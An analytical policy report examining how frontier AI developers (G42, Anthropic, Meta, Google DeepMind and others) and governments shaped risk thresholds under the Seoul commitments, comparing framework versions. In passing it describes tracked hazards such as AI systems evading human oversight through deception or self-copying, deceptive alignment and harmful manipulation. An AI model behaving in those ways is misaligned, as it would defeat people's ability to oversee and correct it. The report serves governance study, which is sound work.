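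A newspaper report from the same day suggests that outsiders also helped identify the hazards. According to The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025), G42 started with an internal risk analysis, "with inputs from external AI safety experts", to identify capabilities of concern, including biological risks, cybersecurity and autonomous operation. The newspaper attributes this account to the framework. The experts may well have been METR and SaferAI, but G42's press release thanks risk experts "including" those two, so there could have been others.

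Outside input therefore probably reached G42's choice of hazards, but it is unclear whether it made a difference. This was G42's first framework, so there is no earlier list to compare it with, and the two hazards for which it set thresholds, biological weapons and cyberattacks, were the obvious ones. Eleven of the twelve frameworks cover biological weapons in some form, by METR's summary, and at least ten cover cyberattacks, so a company that copied its peers without consulting anyone would have ended up with the same list.

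In the press release, G42 says its thresholds address autonomous decision-making as well as biological and cyber threats, but its website lists autonomous operation and advanced manipulation only as potential future additions. METR counts only the biological and cyber threats. If outside experts helped identify autonomy as a danger, G42 seems to have put off acting on it. The experts might have recommended the delay, perhaps because G42's models were not yet capable enough for it to matter, or they might equally have argued for a threshold and been overruled.

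G42 doesn't credit anyone with its thresholds. Its biological threshold, as METR quotes it, has two parts: helping someone with only introductory biology to develop a weapon, or helping to design a new weapon with much greater potential for damage. Magic's is similar, and OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels also distinguish between novices with known threats and experts with new ones. G42 also presumes that a model is below a threshold if it scores worse on relevant public benchmarks than another developer's model that evaluators have found to be definitely below it. This shortcut is sensible for a company behind the leading developers. METR could easily have suggested it, since it has published a sample framework for such companies and offers to talk with developers about their policies, but this is a guess.

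Their help was not an endorsement either. METR says that listing a framework does not imply approval of its substance, and Stelling and colleagues, who worked at SaferAI, later graded G42's framework alongside the other eleven. SaferAI had a conflict of interest there, because it had helped to write the document.

G42 also says it will have an external review of the framework's adequacy every year, and it plans to work with government agencies and academics on emerging standards. The review is more useful, since a reviewer judging adequacy can object to a missing hazard as well as to a lenient threshold. G42 does not name the UAE government in this passage or give any government a part in setting its thresholds.

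### Anthropic, Magic and Google DeepMind

In version 2.2, Anthropic made a firmer promise than OpenAI, but about a later stage. It said it "will solicit" input from external experts when developing and conducting its assessments of capabilities and safeguards. It said only that it "may" do so before making its final decision on those assessments. An expert could help design a test of whether a model has reached CBRN-3, the threshold for helping people with basic technical training, without anyone asking whether that threshold is in the right place.

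Anthropic also promised to commission an outside review about once a year of whether it had followed its main procedures. It expressly excluded "substantive outcomes" from the review, so the reviewer could report that Anthropic had skipped a required test but not that its thresholds were too lenient. Anthropic would notify the US government if a model needed stronger protection than the company's baseline safeguards, but only after applying its threshold.

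Anthropic's board had to approve changes to the policy, including changes to its thresholds, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust may restrain the company's executives, but it hardly counts as an outside actor because it is part of Anthropic's own governance structure.

Magic, a small American developer of coding models, is unusual in linking outside advice directly to a change in a threshold. Under its policy, once one of its models solves more than 50% of the programming problems in LiveCodeBench, Magic must add a full system of tests for dangerous capabilities to the policy before much further development. Magic says it may raise this threshold if public evidence shows that more capable models are safe to spread freely. Raising it would require the board's approval, "with input from external security and AI safety advisers".

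Magic asks for advice on calibrating its threshold at the right moment, when it wants to loosen it and has the most to gain from being too generous. However, the 50% score only marks the point at which serious testing begins, well short of any judgement that a risk is intolerable. Magic also promises "input from relevant experts" when it develops those tests, but it has already chosen the four threat models the experts would help measure: cyberattack, automated AI research, models that replicate themselves, and biological weapons.

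In the passages METR quotes, Google DeepMind does not promise to consult anyone. It sets its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, by analysing the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and working out the minimum capabilities each path requires. Outside input can reach the framework through the annual update, when Google DeepMind says it will review the framework using sources such as research and "information shared through industry forums". It may then change both its "risk domains" and its thresholds.

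Google DeepMind can draw on outside knowledge through the Frontier Model Forum when deciding which hazards to list, as well as when setting trigger levels. Few of the other companies spell this out. The range of outside views is limited because the forum is an industry body made up mostly of other developers. Its experts can tell Google DeepMind what its peers have noticed, but they are less likely to dispute a view that all those peers share.

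### Six companies that describe internal review

The passages on accountability that METR collected from Amazon, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, xAI and Cohere are mostly about who makes decisions within the company. At Amazon, the team that runs the tests reports a breach of a threshold to the senior vice-president for model development, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Senior leadership then reviews the safeguards and decides whether to release the model. At Microsoft, executives in charge of AI governance make the release decision. The company discusses possible improvements to its framework every six months, and its Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews any changes before they are adopted.

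Naver's Future AI Center reports risks to a working group, which takes them to the board or its risk management committee. Nvidia relies on separate risk teams with the authority to intervene in a product's development. It also interviews its engineers, whose intuitions may reveal early warning signs that formal tests miss. These interviews are a good way to find hazards that aren't already listed, but they involve only Nvidia employees.

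xAI says it may notify law enforcement if it learns of an imminent threat of serious harm, which is emergency reporting. Cohere comes nearer to taking outside input, although from an unexpected direction. Its chief scientist decides whether a product is safe to release, and customers may then run tests of their own. Cohere offers to help them meet any "additional thresholds" that they set. This makes some sense for Cohere's list of risks, which includes insecure code and illegal discrimination, since a bank or hospital may know more than Cohere about what could go wrong in its own systems. It would work badly for biological weapons, where the people at risk are seldom the customer.

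The absence of advisers from these passages is only weak evidence that the companies consulted none. Microsoft and Amazon have many contacts with governments and outside specialists, and either might have consulted them without METR quoting a line about it. The passages do show that these companies leave the final decision to their own staff, which the Seoul commitments allow.

### Advice received and advice promised

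An expert consulted after publication can't have influenced the published threshold. G42 credits METR and SaferAI, and OpenAI mentions external consultations; both describe advice they had received by the time they published. Input from Anthropic's experts, Magic's advisers and G42's annual reviewers is promised for the future. It could improve a later version, but the promises don't show how the companies arrived at the version they published.

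OpenAI's sentence about feedback from the Forum and the US government is harder to interpret because it is in the present tense. It describes a standing practice, so it could refer to a meeting last month or only to a willingness to hold one. The words "where appropriate" mean that the sentence commits OpenAI to little. If OpenAI revised its cyber thresholds without speaking to any official, it could say that consultation hadn't been appropriate. Stelling and colleagues found this kind of discretion throughout the frameworks, including in important provisions such as pausing development, and concluded that it limits what outsiders can hold companies to.

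Anthropic's "will solicit", by contrast, is a promise the company could break. A journalist or regulator could ask which experts helped assess a given model, and the lack of an answer would suggest that the company had not kept its promise. A firm promise about testing may be more useful for checking on a company than a vague claim about hazards, even though the vague claim concerns the more important decision.

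### Whether companies consult more than they publish

A company might reply, with some justification, that its framework is meant to set out policy, not to record every conversation behind it. OpenAI named METR and Apollo Research in its update for the Paris summit, but two months later it referred only to unnamed third parties in its framework's section on external participation. Anyone who judged OpenAI by its framework alone would underestimate how many outsiders had worked with it, at least on testing. Stelling and colleagues also warn that documented commitments may not reflect what companies do.

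Companies may also have legal reasons for vague wording. Stelling and colleagues point out that California can fine a developer for violating its own framework. A cautious lawyer would therefore prefer "may" to "will". This explains why a company would avoid promising future consultations, but not why it would leave out past ones, since truthfully reporting a past consultation doesn't commit the company to anything.

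The main difficulty for this reply is that paragraph VIII, on explaining outside involvement, uses "will", while paragraph II uses only "should". A company that consults widely without disclosing it has therefore met the weaker provision but not the stronger one.

Paragraph VII permits secrecy, which partly excuses companies that don't name their advisers, but a company can usually name an adviser without disclosing the advice. OpenAI, for example, says that it needs the US government's help with nuclear weapons risks and explains why, without revealing anything classified.

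Security is an even weaker excuse for not disclosing outside input on which hazards to cover. Once a company has publicly listed biological weapons or loss of control as a hazard, naming whoever proposed it is unlikely to help an attacker. The adviser might want to stay anonymous, but the company could still say that an outside expert suggested it.

In METR's passages on accountability, none of the twelve companies says that it consulted nobody, although paragraph VIII would accept that answer. Readers of the Amazon or Microsoft passages therefore can't tell whether the company took advice privately or took none.

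## What governments' own records show

On 22 May 2024, the day after the companies announced their commitments, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union published a plan for their own thresholds. If these governments had agreed on where the risk from AI becomes severe, a company in any of those countries could have used that threshold as its home government's input.

In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers at the AI Seoul Summit wrote that they "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academics to identify thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. No minister promised to adopt a threshold. The UK government described the plan more firmly in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, saying that countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds.

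Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, said companies would set the level of risk beyond which they would not release a model, while governments would set the level at which risks become severe. A model could exceed the governments' level and still be fit for release with good safeguards. But many of the thresholds companies have published, such as Anthropic's CBRN-3, also mark the point at which a model needs stronger safeguards, so an agreed government level would have been directly useful to companies.

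The ministers were more specific about hazards, naming models that could meaningfully help non-state actors develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They did not name cyberattacks or nuclear weapons. This is the closest the summit came to a joint government list of hazards, and at least one company's list differs from the one its home government signed. The UAE was among the 27 countries, but the Emirati company G42 set thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks and left autonomous operation for a possible later version.

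### What became of the shared thresholds

Much of the follow-up took place at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly wealthy democracies. In a 2024 public consultation, the OECD asked how governments or companies could identify specific thresholds, and what requirements should apply to systems that exceed them. It also helped run a survey of experts that autumn.

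*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports responses from 166 of 379 invited experts, who rated up to 98 statements. Participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that outsiders should be able to verify whether a model has crossed one. They did not agree on how to justify a particular threshold. They wanted companies to report a breach, but did not agree on what else a company should do about it.

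The survey asked separately who should set thresholds and who should provide input. The candidates for setting them included governments, and those for providing input included AI companies, which would reverse the roles in the Seoul commitments. Schuett and colleagues caution that they never asked directly whether thresholds are a suitable tool, so their questions may have implied that they are. The respondents also spoke only for themselves, and their answers don't bind any government.

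The researchers presented preliminary results to an expert group in November 2024, according to an OECD meeting summary (2025). The next public step was a two-hour session near Paris on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit opened. The programme in the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025) lists speakers from Google DeepMind, Meta, the Frontier Model Forum and the UK's AI Safety Institute, as well as specialists in nuclear safety and aviation.

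According to a post on the OECD's website about the session, participants noticed that developers' frameworks concentrate on similar risks, and they warned against groupthink. They wanted companies to keep reassessing their thresholds for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy against a broad range of possible harms. The advice was sensible but came too late to influence frameworks due that same week. The post contains no proposed threshold and ends with open questions, including how to build consensus.

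The leaders' statement from the AI Action Summit (2025) does not mention thresholds either. Its signatories "note the voluntary commitments" made at the two earlier summits. China signed the statement, but the US and the UK did not. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in *France's AI Action Summit* that the subject changed because President Macron wanted to emphasise the adoption of AI and its opportunities more than its risks.

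In August 2025, six months after the ministers' target date, Schuett and colleagues, three of them from the OECD, wrote that it was still unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate. The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, did not revive the plan. TIME reported that the frontier AI commitments released there did not overtly mention earlier attempts to coordinate governments on AI risk. Global Government Forum reported in *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* that one of the two commitments was about gathering evidence on how people use AI. Michael Kratsios, a White House official, said in Delhi that the US would "totally reject global governance of AI".

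Companies therefore had no agreed international threshold to adopt, either at the deadline or a year later. Any government input had to come from individual governments.

### American agreements to test models

The US government is the home government of eleven of the twenty signatories, so its dealings with developers matter most. In August 2024, its AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to major new models before and after their release and work with the companies on ways to evaluate and reduce risks. It also planned to suggest safety improvements to the models.

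The announcement does not mention thresholds or name a hazard, referring only to "a range of risk areas". Most of what it describes fits paragraph I of the Seoul commitments better than paragraph II. Under paragraph I, a company should consider its home government's evaluations when it assesses a model.

The institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which also provide for testing before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations by then, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can see what the underlying model can do. Experts from several agencies take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. The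 hazards are again unnamed, beyond a general reference to national security.

The new agreements built on earlier partnerships that CAISI had renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's priorities. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, identifies the earlier partnerships as those with Anthropic and OpenAI. Together, the two announcements cover five American signatories but do not name Amazon, IBM, Inflection AI, Magic, Meta or Nvidia.

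A test can still influence a threshold. If government chemists found that a model well below a company's trigger level gave dangerous help, the company would have good reason to lower the level. The chemists might also find a danger that the company had not listed. NIST reports neither kind of result. The only changes it mentions are improvements to models and products, which companies could make without changing their frameworks.

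The 2026 agreements also could not have shaped the companies' first published thresholds. METR's count in March 2025 already included frameworks from Google, Microsoft and xAI, more than a year before CAISI announced its agreements with them. Testing under those agreements could still inform a revision, and American officials may have spoken to the three companies before the agreements.

CAISI's mandate could include advice on thresholds. The commerce secretary has made it the industry's main contact in government for testing, joint research and "best practice development", and the last of these would surely include how to choose a threshold.

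### British guidance and the San Francisco meeting

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published in 2023 before the Seoul summit, recommended that developers set risk thresholds in advance. The government meant the paper to inform companies' safety policies but stressed that nobody had to follow it. Officials consulted companies, academics and civil society while writing it. The paper was public and some developers had helped with it, so a recommendation that later appeared in a company's framework might have started with the government or with the industry.

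The UK also tested models. The UK government (2023) recorded that, at Bletchley in November 2023, governments and developers recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models for national security, safety and societal risks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, published just before the Seoul summit, when the institute was called the AI Safety Institute, gave results from its tests of publicly available models in April 2024. The tests covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, the strength of safeguards, and autonomous behaviour. The institute had therefore chosen to examine autonomy before ministers named it in Seoul, but choosing what to test itself did not amount to advising companies on what to track.

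The best documented opportunity for outsiders to comment on thresholds was a conference in the San Francisco Bay Area on 21 and 22 November 2024. The UK AI Security Institute organised it with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and planned for about 100 people. In its call for submissions, published in *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks* (2024), the institute invited signatories to present their current or draft frameworks "to solicit feedback and discussion". The conference was less than three months before the Paris deadline, when companies could still change their drafts.

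In the call, the institute also asked how companies defined their thresholds, how anyone could check that a threshold was adequate, and "Who should set thresholds and why?" So four months after Seoul, it still treated that last question as open. It asked separately what chances outsiders had to contribute to frameworks. Under threat modelling, it asked how large the different risks were, which might have led to a discussion of hazards missing from companies' lists.

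It is less clear how much of the advice would have come from the British government. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request about the guest list says that the organisers mainly wanted employees of the signatory companies who worked on the commitments, followed by researchers in areas such as risk modelling. The department intended to include few people from its own institute. Companies would therefore have heard mostly from one another and from academics.

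Peter Kyle, who had succeeded Donelan, expected the discussions to give companies "a clear focus" on where to strengthen their plans, according to the UK government's *UK to bring global AI developers together ahead of AI Action Summit*. That announcement, the call for submissions and the information response all date from before the conference, so they show what the organisers wanted to discuss but not which companies brought a draft or what anyone advised them to change. The institute said it intended to publish edited proceedings with most of the submissions. These could document the consultation, but showing that the advice had any effect would require comparing a draft before and after it.

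### Google DeepMind and the home-government test

Google DeepMind is the only developer whose home government might seem to be Britain's. Its main office is in London, and it wrote the framework that Google published. Government documents name it inconsistently. The Bletchley statement lists Google and Google DeepMind as separate participants, the British press release on the Seoul commitments puts "Google / Google DeepMind" on one line, and the text of the commitments has only "Google".

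Google signed and has its headquarters in California, so its home government is that of the United States. NIST takes the same view in its 2026 announcement, which includes Google DeepMind among "leading U.S. AI labs". If Google DeepMind had signed in its own name, its home government would arguably have been the UK's, because the definition does not mention ownership.

Google may still consult the British institute as another kind of trusted actor. If it consulted no American officials, it could say their input was not "appropriate".

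The same reasoning applies to British tests of models from OpenAI and other American companies. The two governments' roles are sometimes hard to separate. Under the 2024 agreements, the US institute planned to give Anthropic and OpenAI feedback "in close collaboration" with the British institute, so a British scientist's suggestion could reach an American company through the US government.

### South Korea, the UAE, Canada, France and China

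The other nine signatories have five home governments between them. The table combines METR's December 2025 count of published frameworks, the signatures on the ministerial statement, and CSIS's list of the first members of an international network of AI safety institutes, from *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024).

| Home government | Signatories with a published framework | Signed the ministerial statement | Initial member of the institute network |
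|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Naver | Yes | Yes |
| UAE | G42 | Yes | No |
| Canada | Cohere | Yes | Yes |
| France | None | Yes | Yes |
| China | None | No | No |

None of the summit statements or institute announcements described above records any of these governments advising Naver, Samsung, G42, Cohere, Mistral or Zhipu on a threshold. The closest is a comment by South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-Ho, in the UK government's press release on the company commitments. He hoped that companies would keep talking to governments and build "cooperative networks" with "the 'AI Safety Institute'", but he was describing future contact and did not mention thresholds.

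This is weak evidence, because most of these documents are British, American or multinational. If Korean officials advised Naver, or Emirati officials advised G42, their own ministries would be more likely to have a record of it, perhaps only in Korean or Arabic.

Of the five governments, only the UAE's could have helped set a published capability threshold. Mistral and the Chinese signatories had published no framework by December 2025, and METR found no capability thresholds in Naver's or Cohere's frameworks. The UAE's G42 credits two non-profits, METR and SaferAI, with help on its framework.

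### Nuclear weapons

A government's help is hardest to replace when the relevant knowledge is secret. A biologist at a university can judge many answers about pathogens, but much of the knowledge needed to judge answers about nuclear weapon design is classified. A company may therefore be unable to write a good test by itself, or even to recognise a dangerous result. OpenAI gives this as a reason to ask national security officials how to assess nuclear risks.

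The best known case involves Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that the NNSA had been assessing its models for nuclear proliferation risks since 2024. It said the two had also worked with the department's national laboratories to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and worrying ones. Anthropic reported 96% accuracy in preliminary tests and said it was already using the classifier on conversations with Claude.

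Anthropic described assessments, which are tests, and a classifier, which is a safeguard. Both belong to the stages after a company has chosen its hazards and thresholds. The classifier cannot be the reason nuclear weapons are on Anthropic's list, because the Frontier Model Forum had recorded thresholds covering all four kinds of CBRN weapon three months before the announcement. The agency's earlier assessments might have influenced the list or the thresholds, but Anthropic did not say that they had.

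It is harder to rule out that the NNSA helped calibrate the threshold than that it added a hazard to the framework. Under CBRN-3, somebody has to decide how much help counts as "significant", and for nuclear weapons the people best able to decide hold security clearances. If the NNSA's specialists judge that a certain kind of answer would bring an attacker meaningfully closer to a bomb, they may in effect set the trigger level without changing the framework's wording. Anthropic's announcements don't show whether this happened.

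The case also shows a weakness in the home-government clause. Of the signatories' six home countries, only the US, France and China have nuclear weapons. Canada could not give Cohere the kind of help that the NNSA gave Anthropic, and South Korea and the UAE could not give it to their companies either. The UK has the expertise, but it is not the home government of any signatory.

### What an empty public record can show

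A government might give advice without publishing it, and nuclear weapons are the clearest example. Paragraph VII of the commitments allows for this by letting companies share details privately with "their respective home governments or appointed body". The British information response shows the same problem on a small scale. The department confirmed that it held the information requested about the San Francisco conference, including a list of invitees that a reader could not have known about from the announcement alone, but it withheld individual names as personal data.

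The announcements are also summaries. NIST describes the 2024 agreements in a few paragraphs, and a memorandum of understanding can contain much more than its press release. Informal advice might appear in neither, so a phone call between an official and a company's safety team could change a threshold without leaving a public record.

Secrecy doesn't fully explain why NIST's announcements leave out advice on thresholds. NIST announced that its agreements support classified testing, and it could have added that they cover advice on thresholds without revealing the thresholds themselves. It wrote the announcements to advertise cooperation with industry, so it had a reason to mention such advice if it was an important part of the work. The omission is modest evidence that it wasn't, at least under these agreements.

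The missing records are much weaker evidence that a company broke its promise. Paragraph II calls for a home government's input only "as appropriate", and the company itself promised in paragraph VIII to explain how outsiders were involved. Even if it were proven that American officials had never commented on a company's thresholds, the company could still reply that it had consulted other trusted actors instead.

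## How the lists of tracked hazards changed between versions

Meta and Google DeepMind have both added hazards to their lists since the Seoul summit, and neither credits a named outsider for an addition. Meta says its work on loss of control came from internal research, and Google DeepMind says the same of its harmful manipulation category. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list, using criteria it had partly taken from Meta. Outsiders may have influenced any of these decisions, but most of the evidence for this is general remarks about consulting experts.

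Meta's two versions are the easiest to compare because Meta kept the structure and many of the sentences in version 2, and appended a log of the main changes. Meta (2025) published version 1.1 of its *Frontier AI Framework* on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit. Version 2, renamed the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, followed on 7 April 2026. Meta opened version 1.1 by saying that the framework was in line with the Seoul commitments, but didn't mention them in the introduction to version 2.

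### Meta's four criteria

Meta builds its list from "catastrophic outcomes", such as the spread of known biological weapons to people with little skill. In both versions, an outcome has to meet four criteria:

- Plausible: Meta can trace a causal path to the outcome and write at least one threat scenario that it can simulate.
- Catastrophic: the harm would be large, devastating and potentially irreversible.
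- Net new: nobody could already bring about the outcome at that scale, with those attackers or at that cost.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or nobody could feasibly undo it.

Meta applies the criteria itself. Under version 2, its Director of Alignment and Risk is responsible for updating the framework, and the director and the Chief AI Officer both confirm each update. Outsiders can contribute to the list of hazards at an earlier stage, through workshops that both versions provide for. These workshops bring together experts, "including external subject matter experts where relevant", to identify new outcomes and threat scenarios. Paragraph II of the Seoul commitments doesn't provide for outside input on the list.

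In a footnote to the workshop procedure, Meta says that for certain catastrophic risks the work will "necessarily include working with government officials", because they have the knowledge to assess those risks properly. This is firmer than the usual "where appropriate", but Meta doesn't say which risks it means. Nuclear weapons are the obvious candidate, but on nuclear and radiological risk Meta promises only to keep talking to "threat modeling experts", who may or may not work for a government.

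The criteria limit what an outside expert can achieve. Even if a workshop participant convinced Meta that a danger was real, severe and new, it would fail the plausibility test if nobody had worked out how to simulate it. A harm that builds up gradually, such as declining trust in the news, would probably fail the fourth test however serious it became. Meta says it deals with such harms through other safety processes.

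Meta made one important change to the criteria that it left out of the change log. In version 1.1, an outcome was net new if people could not bring it about "with existing tools and resources". Version 2 adds "but without access to general-purpose AI". Under the old wording, a rival's model that could already help amateurs make a weapon would arguably count as an existing tool. The outcome would then no longer be new, and Meta could take it off the list. Under the new wording, Meta compares the danger with a world that has no such models, so a rival's release is no longer a reason to remove a hazard.

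Seven months earlier, Google DeepMind had begun measuring misuse against a similar baseline, a world without generative AI. Meta may have copied the idea, or both companies may have noticed the same problem. Neither company credits an adviser with the idea.

### Loss of control

Meta's version 1.1 covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Version 2 added loss of control, which Meta defines as people no longer being able to steer, change, confine or switch off an AI system with potentially large real-world effects, and having no practical way to regain that power. The two outcomes it tracks under this heading are losing the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment and to monitor its behaviour in operation.

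Meta says it identified these two outcomes through "internal research and threat modeling", which found that many routes to a loss of control involve the failure of the same few safeguards. This explains why Meta chose these outcomes but doesn't fully explain why it decided to track loss of control at all. Meta doesn't credit that decision to anyone inside or outside the company.

The addition reversed part of Meta's earlier reasoning. In 2025 Meta wanted to focus on the most urgent outcomes instead of "spreading efforts across a wide range of theoretical risks". In the corresponding passage of version 2, Meta says its approach also allows it to evaluate "emergent, less substantiated risks". Meta had already touched on the subject in version 1.1, where it treated deception and automated AI research as complications in measuring other hazards. It said deception could make test results unreliable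 and automated AI research could make a model's other abilities more dangerous.

It is doubtful whether the new category meets Meta's own criteria, because failing to evaluate a model isn't a catastrophe in itself and the harm that follows need not be immediate. In a footnote, Meta assumes that catastrophic harm "would eventually materialize" once a system stops performing as intended. It also says that many possible harms may not be foreseeable, so it tracks failures of control instead of listing the harms. That is a sensible way to handle a danger that is hard to describe in detail. But Meta had to broaden what it counts as an outcome to include the category, which suggests that its criteria are less fixed than they appear.

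Meta also lists "emerging" risks that it thinks deserve investigation but can't yet test rigorously. They include nuclear and radiological weapons, where it considers access to materials a bigger obstacle than access to knowledge, and physical autonomy, meaning AI that operates machines such as drones or infrastructure such as power grids. Meta is also studying two further forms of loss of control, in which people can no longer oversee AI decisions effectively or an organisation can no longer contain a system. None of these risks has a threshold, so none can hold up a release. Among the hazards Meta added, only the two forms of loss of control that it already tests for have thresholds.

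### From "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute"

According to its change log, Meta replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute to" as the main standard for deciding whether a model is High or Critical risk. Under the old standard, the model had to be an essential controlling factor in a threat scenario, which Meta explained in version 1.1 as meaning that the scenario would not occur without that particular model. The new standard requires only that the model be a material factor, which is much easier to meet because an attacker might have several sources of help that each matter.

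| Level | Trigger in version 1.1 | Response in version 1.1 | Trigger in version 2 | Response in version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Stop development | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Develop with mitigations |
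| High | The model gives significant uplift towards a scenario but does not enable it | Do not release | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate | The model gives no significant uplift | Release | The model could not substantially contribute to a scenario | Deploy |

The change matters less at the High level than it appears from the log. Version 1.1 required only that a High model give "significant uplift", not that it uniquely enable anything, and it isn't obvious that a substantial contribution is a lower bar. The Critical level did change, because a model can now reach it by being one material factor among several, as long as the danger arises while Meta is still developing the model. Meta kept the old standard for dangers that arise from deployment.

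Meta softened its responses at the same time. It no longer says it will stop development at the Critical level, although paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments commits signatories not to develop a model at all if they can't keep its risk below the threshold. The practical difference may be small, because the old halt applied only while Meta couldn't mitigate the risk. Version 2 allows development to continue only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". Still, a breach of that condition would be harder to detect than a failure to stop.

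The change log also does not mention that version 2 removed a troubling procedure. Under version 1.1, if a model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, Meta would look for other obstacles between that scenario and the catastrophe. If it found any, it could add new scenarios to the framework and reclassify the model from Critical to High. Meta could therefore have moved the threshold after a model crossed it. Removing this procedure may be a greater improvement than the new trigger.

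Meta also changed its cyber thresholds. One outcome in version 1.1 was the fully automated compromise of a company network protected by best-practice security. In version 2, the network can have just the security typical of its kind, and the AI only has to contribute substantially to the attack. But the attack must also cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss, so the threshold is now easier to reach for some attacks and harder for others.

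In version 1.1, Meta said the science of evaluation couldn't support definite numbers for uplift, but version 2 includes several numerical cutoffs. Meta rates a model's cyber risk as moderate or lower if the model solves fewer than 75% of the simple hacking challenges in every category, with ten attempts at each. For loss of control, one trigger for closer testing is the ability to consistently complete software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more.

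Meta's new numbers include minimum scores on BioTIER, a test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Before Meta releases a model with dangerous biological abilities, the model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on the test, and at least 40% of the time under common attacks on its safeguards. Meta presents these percentages as its own criteria and credits nobody with any of the new numbers.

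Version 2 requires Meta to publish a justification for each modification in the change log. The log attached to version 2 describes the changes but doesn't give reasons for them. For loss of control, the closest thing to a reason is in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), an announcement published a day later, where Meta writes that it is evaluating how models perform with greater autonomy as they become more advanced. The announcement doesn't name any outside party.

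When Meta later applied its thresholds, the hazards already on its list required safeguards before release, while the new one, loss of control, required testing but no further safeguards. In its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026), Meta said it could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, had reached the High level for chemical and biological weapons and for cyberattacks. It rated the model moderate or lower for loss of control. Meta released the model after adding safeguards that, in its judgement, brought the risk down to moderate or lower in every domain.

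### Google DeepMind's four versions

Google DeepMind published its first framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the companies announced the Seoul commitments. It has revised the framework three times, most recently in April 2026 with version 3.1.

| Hazard | 1.0 (May 2024) | 2.0 (February 2025) | 3.0 (September 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Biological, two levels | All CBRN, one level | All CBRN, one level | All CBRN, one level and a new lower one |
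| Cyberattack | Two levels | Two levels | One level | One level |
| Accelerated AI research | Two levels | Two levels | Two levels | Two levels |
| Autonomy | One level | Removed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Misalignment | Candidate for inclusion | Two levels, as "deceptive alignment" | Two levels, illustrative only | One lower level, grouped with AI research |
| Harmful manipulation | Not listed | Not listed | One exploratory level | One exploratory level |

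In its plans for future work in the first version, Google DeepMind (2024) named two possible additions: misaligned AI, meaning systems that act against people, and chemical, radiological and nuclear risks, which it was already testing for. Google DeepMind (2025) added both in version 2.0 on 4 February 2025. The company had named them before Seoul, so nobody it consulted afterwards could have been the first to suggest them. Advice might still have affected when Google DeepMind added them or how it defined the levels.

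Google said in *Responsible AI* that since the first version of its framework it had worked with experts in industry, academia and government to deepen its understanding of the risks, the tests and the safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) says much the same. The work on risks could include the choice of hazards, but Google names no expert and links no change to anyone's advice.

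Google DeepMind also removed the autonomy category in version 2.0. It had covered the misuse of models that could acquire resources and sustain copies of themselves. The new category, deceptive alignment, covers systems that deliberately undermine human control. The two overlap only partly, since a person could release a self-sustaining model without the model deceiving anybody. Google DeepMind doesn't explain the removal in the main text of version 2.0.

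Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 3.0, added harmful manipulation to its list of tracked hazards in September. The category covers models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, leading to severe harm. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, say that the addition builds on the company's own research into how generative AI manipulates people. They credit collaborations with experts in industry, academia and government for the update as a whole, but not specifically for this addition.

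The same version weakened the company's commitment on misalignment. Google DeepMind relabelled its two misalignment levels as "illustrative only", left misalignment out of its list of identified risk domains, and set no criteria for accepting the risk. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, restored the lower level in almost the same words and added a process for assessing and accepting the risk, but dropped the higher level.

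The revived level belongs to a new tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is "significant" but not "severe". The company's older Critical Capability Levels cover severe harm. In 2025 the company had described the same ability to undermine human control as a critical level, so it has lowered its classification of the harm while strengthening its response. No one is credited with that judgement, although outside advice could well have been useful.

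### How Google DeepMind recalibrated its thresholds

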